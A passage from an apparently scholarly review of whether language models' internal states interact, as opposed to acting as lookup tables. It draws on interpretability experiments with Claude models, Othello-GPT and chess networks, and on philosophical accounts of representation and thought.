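| Mental arithmetic in Claude models | Shown: 21 and 42 | Shown: later values follow the swap | Shown: fixed scores can't give last digits | Shown: a sum inside a journal citation |
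| Othello | Shown: flipped discs | Shown: edits change the predicted moves | Shown: fixed scores fail with two directions | Shown: boards no game can reach |
| Chess | Partly shown: skill, less clearly future moves | Shown: edits change the chosen moves | Partly shown: skill combines with position | Partly shown: legal but poor moves on odd boards |

Othello-GPT satisfies the criterion best, though it is the network least like a chatbot. Arithmetic matches it in the table, but the arithmetic row combines results from several models. Researchers traced 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but found the separate path for last digits in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody has shown all four properties in one language model on the same calculation.

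### Why questions about countries are weak tests

The lower marks for factual questions may be due more to the questions than to the networks. A network could answer every question about a country's capital, language or continent correctly by adding fixed lists of scores, as in the emerald example. Correct answers therefore can't rule out this method, however many countries researchers swap.

Seasons would make a better test. Summer follows spring and precedes autumn, while winter precedes spring and follows autumn. Suppose a network has inferred spring from a mention of daffodils, and researchers swap spring for autumn. If the question asks for the next season, the answer should change from summer to winter. If it asks for the previous season, the answer should change from winter to summer. In a network that only adds scores, the swap changes winter's lead over summer by

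$$\big[s_{\text{autumn}}(\text{winter}) - s_{\text{autumn}}(\text{summer})\big] - \big[s_{\text{spring}}(\text{winter}) - s_{\text{spring}}(\text{summer})\big]$$

where $s_x(y)$ is the number of points that state $x$ gives to answer $y$. The question doesn't appear in this expression, so the swap would push towards the same season both times, and the network could not get all four answers right. The last digits of sums and the lines of discs in Othello have this crossed structure, which is why they give clearer evidence of interaction.

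An experiment on Claude that Dehaene and Naccache describe comes closer to this design. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers then asked it either to name that country or to name a different one. When they removed the lens direction for France in the earlier of the layers where the lens works, the model could still name France but failed about five times as often to avoid the name when asked for a different country. Removing the direction in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

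If the early state always pushed towards the word "France", removing it should never have made the word more likely. A constant push away from the word is also implausible, because the lens picks directions that make a word more likely across many texts. So the effect of the state seems to depend on the instruction. The result would be weaker evidence for this if removing an unrelated concept had the same effect, since avoiding a word may be easier to disrupt than saying it.

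### Steps that are themselves lookups

Someone could accept that every intermediate step occurs and still argue that the network only uses lookup tables. The network looks up Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, so perhaps it has a chain of small tables instead of one large one.

Nanda describes single steps in much this way in the commentary collected by Anthropic. In the Michael Jordan example, the network combines the two names into a key, which the feedforward layers use to look up stored facts about him, as in a database. Later layers then select the fact needed to complete the sentence.

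The interaction criterion concerns how steps affect each other, so it allows a step to be a table lookup. In a chain, the result of the first lookup determines which entry the second one reads, whereas no entry in Block's machine is used to look up another. Small tables are also part of processes that people wouldn't usually call table lookup. Someone who multiplies 47 by 8, for example, recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 and 4 × 8 is 32, and then combines the results. Similarly, a computer chip consists largely of gates whose behaviour can be described by a table of a few rows.

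The architecture also allows more than a chain of fixed responses. Attention multiplies the information it moves between two positions by a weight that depends on the vectors at both. A question can therefore control how much of a stored fact reaches the answer. Attribution graphs can't show whether this happens in a particular case because they hold the attention weights fixed.

The objection still shows how little a two-hop answer requires. Two lookups in the right order count as interaction if the second depends jointly on the bridge entity and the relation, but they make up a very short train of thought.

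Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) addresses a stronger version of the table view. Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of text from its training data. Yetman points out that this could merely describe the task of predicting text. If it is a claim about the algorithm, it means that the model draws its outputs, partly at random, from a learned table of word combinations.

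Against that claim, Yetman cites Othello-GPT's success on openings missing from its training data, and an experiment on colours by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model 60 examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the colours' relative positions. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. Memorised pairings could not have helped with the rotated colours. However, the accuracy is modest, and the scores do not show which internal states produced the answers.

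Yetman agrees that behaviour can't settle the matter. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route might have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a rule such as taking every second right. Her arrival doesn't show which method she used. This is why Yetman turns to interventions, and why the edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board are much stronger evidence than its success on new games.

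A more abstract argument in the same paper is less convincing. Yetman says a language model is either a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and no representations, or something more powerful, which must have a memory it can both read and write. But every physical computer has a finite number of states, as does a transformer with limited text length and numerical precision. In principle, a table could match the behaviour of either, but we could not infer from that match whether states inside the machine affect one another.

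Yetman says that models certainly look things up sometimes. Millière and Buckner make a similar concession in their 2026 survey. They say that language models are not literally Block's machine, because models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But they take more seriously the sceptical view that models succeed by interpolation, filling in between familiar examples, and fail when a task is too unlike anything they have seen.

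Interpolation and interaction can coexist, because interpolation concerns which inputs a network can handle and interaction concerns what happens inside it when it handles them. For example, the small networks trained on invented facts used a middle step but failed when the second fact had never served as a second step in training. This failure supports the sceptic's view of the networks' limits, but it doesn't imply that they had no middle step.

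### Shortcuts beside the computed route

Haiku has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and Othello-GPT has a late-game shortcut. Both exist alongside a path that goes through an intermediate step. An intermediate step could therefore be present and connected to the output but make no difference to most answers.

Yetman compares this kind of redundancy to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Either would have been enough, so preventing one would not have saved the house. With a network, researchers can run the same input again and remove each cause in turn.

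They also have to remove both causes together. Suppose "Austin" needs five points to win, and gets six from Texas and six from the direct link. Removing either one leaves "Austin" winning, so two separate tests that record only the winning answer would miss both contributions. Measuring the loss of points would reveal them, unless later layers compensated.

Yetman argues that a second cause is part of an explanation and doesn't undermine it, as when a beaver builds a dam both because it hears running water and because it copies other beavers. This supports the claim that the model's representation of Texas is one cause of the answer, but it doesn't show how much that representation contributed. For most of the language-model cases, nobody has measured the two routes separately and together on the same questions.

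The criterion can be satisfied weakly, when interacting states contribute to an answer that the network would have reached anyway. To show that the answer depended on the interaction, researchers would have to block the middle step at normal strength, leave the shortcut alone, and find that the answer changes. The arithmetic results come closest to showing this, because a shortcut is so unlikely there.

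### States that researchers insert

Researchers sometimes had to activate features in Haiku at up to eight times their normal strength to get their results. A network in this state may behave in ways it never does without intervention.

Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the usual philosophical account of causation behind these tests. On this account, one variable directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. The intervention doesn't have to occur naturally. They compare such interventions with neuroscientists' use of light to switch neurons on and with drugs that target particular receptors.

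The drug comparison supports the method but also shows its weakness, because a drug's effect depends heavily on the dose. A response to an extreme intervention shows that a causal connection exists, but not that it has much effect at ordinary strengths. The objection therefore matters most for the strongly amplified swaps, and least for Sonnet's swaps at normal strength and for vectors copied from other real runs.

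Even an unnatural state can be informative if the network responds to it in an orderly way, as Othello-GPT did with boards that no game can produce. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, and inserted the direction for "lightning" while it read the message. In most trials of this kind, the model named the inserted concept when it reported what it had detected. "Lightning" did not appear earlier in the reply, so the insertion did not simply force the model to output the word.

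Researchers can also avoid the problem by changing the prompt instead of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet the same passage after two different questions. They asked it to predict the next word in one prompt and to name that word's part of speech in the other. Sonnet predicted an adjective in the first case, but the lens did not show the word "adjective" anywhere in the passage. After the second question, the lens showed "adjective" at three positions.

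The passage was identical, so the question must have changed which states formed while the model read it. This happened in an ordinary run, with nothing inserted. But this doesn't show that the model used the new state.

### Influence without loops

Read literally, "affect *one another*" means that states influence each other in both directions. In a forward pass, a state can affect only later layers, which cannot affect it in return.

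The workspace paper draws on a theory that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to this theory, specialised processes in the brain run mostly without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Loops of activity between brain regions keep it there. A transformer has no such loops within a pass and only responds to its input, which Dehaene and Naccache regard as a key difference from the brain.

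Dehaene and Naccache mention two partial substitutes. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and a model that keeps generating text can feed its earlier results into later passes. The second creates a loop, but outside the single forward pass this report examines.

The one-way flow matters less than it seems, because no event in a brain affects its own past either. When two thoughts influence each other, the first affects a later state of the second, which then affects a later state of the first. A transformer could do the same over its layers. For example, a state for green in layer 20 could change a state for gems in layer 30, which could then change a state for green in layer 40. The number of layers limits how often this can happen.

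None of the experiments traces influence from one concept to another and back. In the arithmetic example, the steps go from 21 to 42 to 49. Nobody has therefore shown that a forward pass meets the criterion if it requires influence in both directions. The arithmetic and Othello results do satisfy a weaker reading, which requires only that one state changes what another does, and that reading is enough to distinguish these networks from Block's machine.

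The workspace theory requires more than interaction. Dehaene and Naccache interpret Sonnet's use of the same concept for many different questions as evidence of global availability. But availability doesn't guarantee interaction, because many processes could read the same state without that state affecting any other state in the shared space.

Butlin and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI could be conscious, distinguish between a set of accessible representations, a unified stream of them, and the full workspace the theory describes. They find strong evidence for the set. In a stream, the current representations would influence which ones enter next, and they would act through shared mechanisms. In a mere set, representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might act through separate mechanisms and hardly affect each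 other.

They count the arithmetic as evidence that earlier contents shape later ones, but not that all the current contents act together. They find the evidence for common mechanisms inconclusive. For example, attention heads that copy lens directions well on average might each copy only part of them. A full workspace would also connect specialised modules, and the workspace paper offers no evidence that Claude has any. The interaction criterion doesn't require modules or a unified stream, so these gaps weaken the comparison with the brain more than they weaken the case that the criterion is met.

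One experiment does suggest that concepts compete. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the usual vectors for the two names. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in sentences such as one about a place somebody's sister had always wanted to visit. In early layers, the activation followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

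If the network only added the two contributions, its response would have kept changing gradually with the mixture. Two independent thresholds could produce sharp changes, but some mixtures would usually activate both countries or neither. Competition between the two states is therefore a natural explanation, although the experiment did not trace how one might suppress the other. Dehaene and Naccache also report that Claude did somewhat worse at arithmetic when it had to hold an unrelated concept in mind, which fits a shared capacity limit.

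### Examples chosen to suit the methods

Most of the best-known cases come from researchers looking for cases that would work, such as chess puzzles with one clear line of play.

One well-tested example is enough to show that transformers *can* compute a middle step, so this selection weakens only claims about how often they do. Later studies that counted failures, such as the test of Gemma on questions about capitals, help with this problem. But the researchers wrote those questions to need a middle step, so even an accurate success rate doesn't show how a model handles ordinary text.

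The evidence from ordinary text is harder to interpret. Removing the strongest lens directions changed relatively few of Sonnet's next-word predictions. Perhaps most predictions don't depend on an inferred concept, or perhaps they depend on concepts in a form the lens can't detect, as the line-break experiment suggests.

Selection can also make the states seem more connected than they are. The lens favours influential directions, and Butlin and colleagues point out that each might work in its own way. This is less of a concern for the Othello results, because Li and colleagues reported average errors over whole test sets of edited boards.

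### What each conclusion assumes

People often conflate three conclusions: that a network isn't a plain lookup table, that it meets the interaction criterion, and that it thinks.

The first conclusion assumes only that a plain lookup table is a store of finished answers. Under that definition, networks that handle unreachable Othello boards or new chains of invented facts aren't using one for those tasks. The conclusion may not hold for other tasks, since the same network may well look up a familiar fact directly.

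The second conclusion also requires two assumptions, that the network isn't just adding separate contributions and that what researchers see when they intervene happens in normal runs too. Both are well supported for Othello and fairly well supported for arithmetic. For questions like the one about Dallas, the first assumption is plausible but unproved.

The third conclusion also assumes that interacting states are sufficient for thought. This is hard to accept because the strongest evidence of interaction comes from Othello-GPT, a tiny network that can only predict moves. We could say that it thinks a little about Othello, or we could require more than interaction for thought. McDermott's argument challenges whether interaction is necessary at all. If a table compiled from a working mind would still think, a system could think without meeting the criterion.

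Training a model to predict the next token does not rule out the third conclusion or give a reason to reject evidence about the model's internal states. Millière and Buckner call the opposing argument the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Most chatbots are also later trained toward other goals. Rejecting this argument does not show that the models think.

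On Yetman's account, a system represents something if an internal state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets all four conditions. But a single state could meet them without affecting any other representation, so the account supports inference and use more directly than interaction. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to beliefs or understanding.

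Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask for more and also say what would be missing. They argue that language models satisfy five conditions drawn from different theories of representation:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- The states causally affect behaviour.
- Reasoning with them follows familiar patterns.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
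- They arise from a process of selection, such as training.

The condition about reasoning comes closest to the interaction criterion, since reasoning requires one representation to lead to another. But Goldstein and Levinstein take having a mind in the everyday sense to mean having beliefs, desires and intentions, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find suggestive evidence of these in games but don't consider it decisive. Block's remark about mental states also concerned beliefs and desires. On the evidence so far, a state representing Texas that helps produce "Austin" is neither, so the experiments test a weaker version of what Block had in mind.

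According to Grzankowski, evidence about internal states matters even without a full theory of intelligence. When a child or a crow solves a problem, we already know that its brain resembles ours in relevant ways, which helps us infer intelligence from its clever behaviour. We lack this knowledge about a language model trained on much of the internet, so its success could be like that of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it.

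Grzankowski thinks that examining a model's internal workings can supply some of the missing support. Grzankowski doesn't offer necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence, but says that the classic examples of unintelligent machines lack flexibility and sensitivity to meaning. Swaps that produce the right new answer to several questions are evidence of both. They make mimicry a worse explanation in those cases, but they don't show that the model is thinking.

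A final possible premise is that thinking needs a particular format. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, grants that language models represent things but argues that they do so differently from people. A list orders its items, unlike a set, but has less structure than a graph or an array. Klein assumes that human language and thought need more structure than a list, and argues that the residual stream supports a list at best. If Klein is right, a transformer could meet the interaction criterion and still produce language very differently from people. Klein archived the paper as a draft and is "not entirely happy with it", though still committed to the general argument. The paper's examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model.

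Othello-GPT is some evidence against this view. Its input is a list of moves, but editing its representation of one square changes which moves it predicts along rows, columns and diagonals, much as if it had an array. Klein allows that a system can build complex formats from simpler ones, provided it also has the right operations. But Othello-GPT may have the operations for only one board. The residual stream might hold just the contents of 64 labelled squares, while the fixed weights encode which squares are neighbours. The network could then use a board without being able to build a new structure for a new problem, as people do when they understand an unfamiliar sentence.
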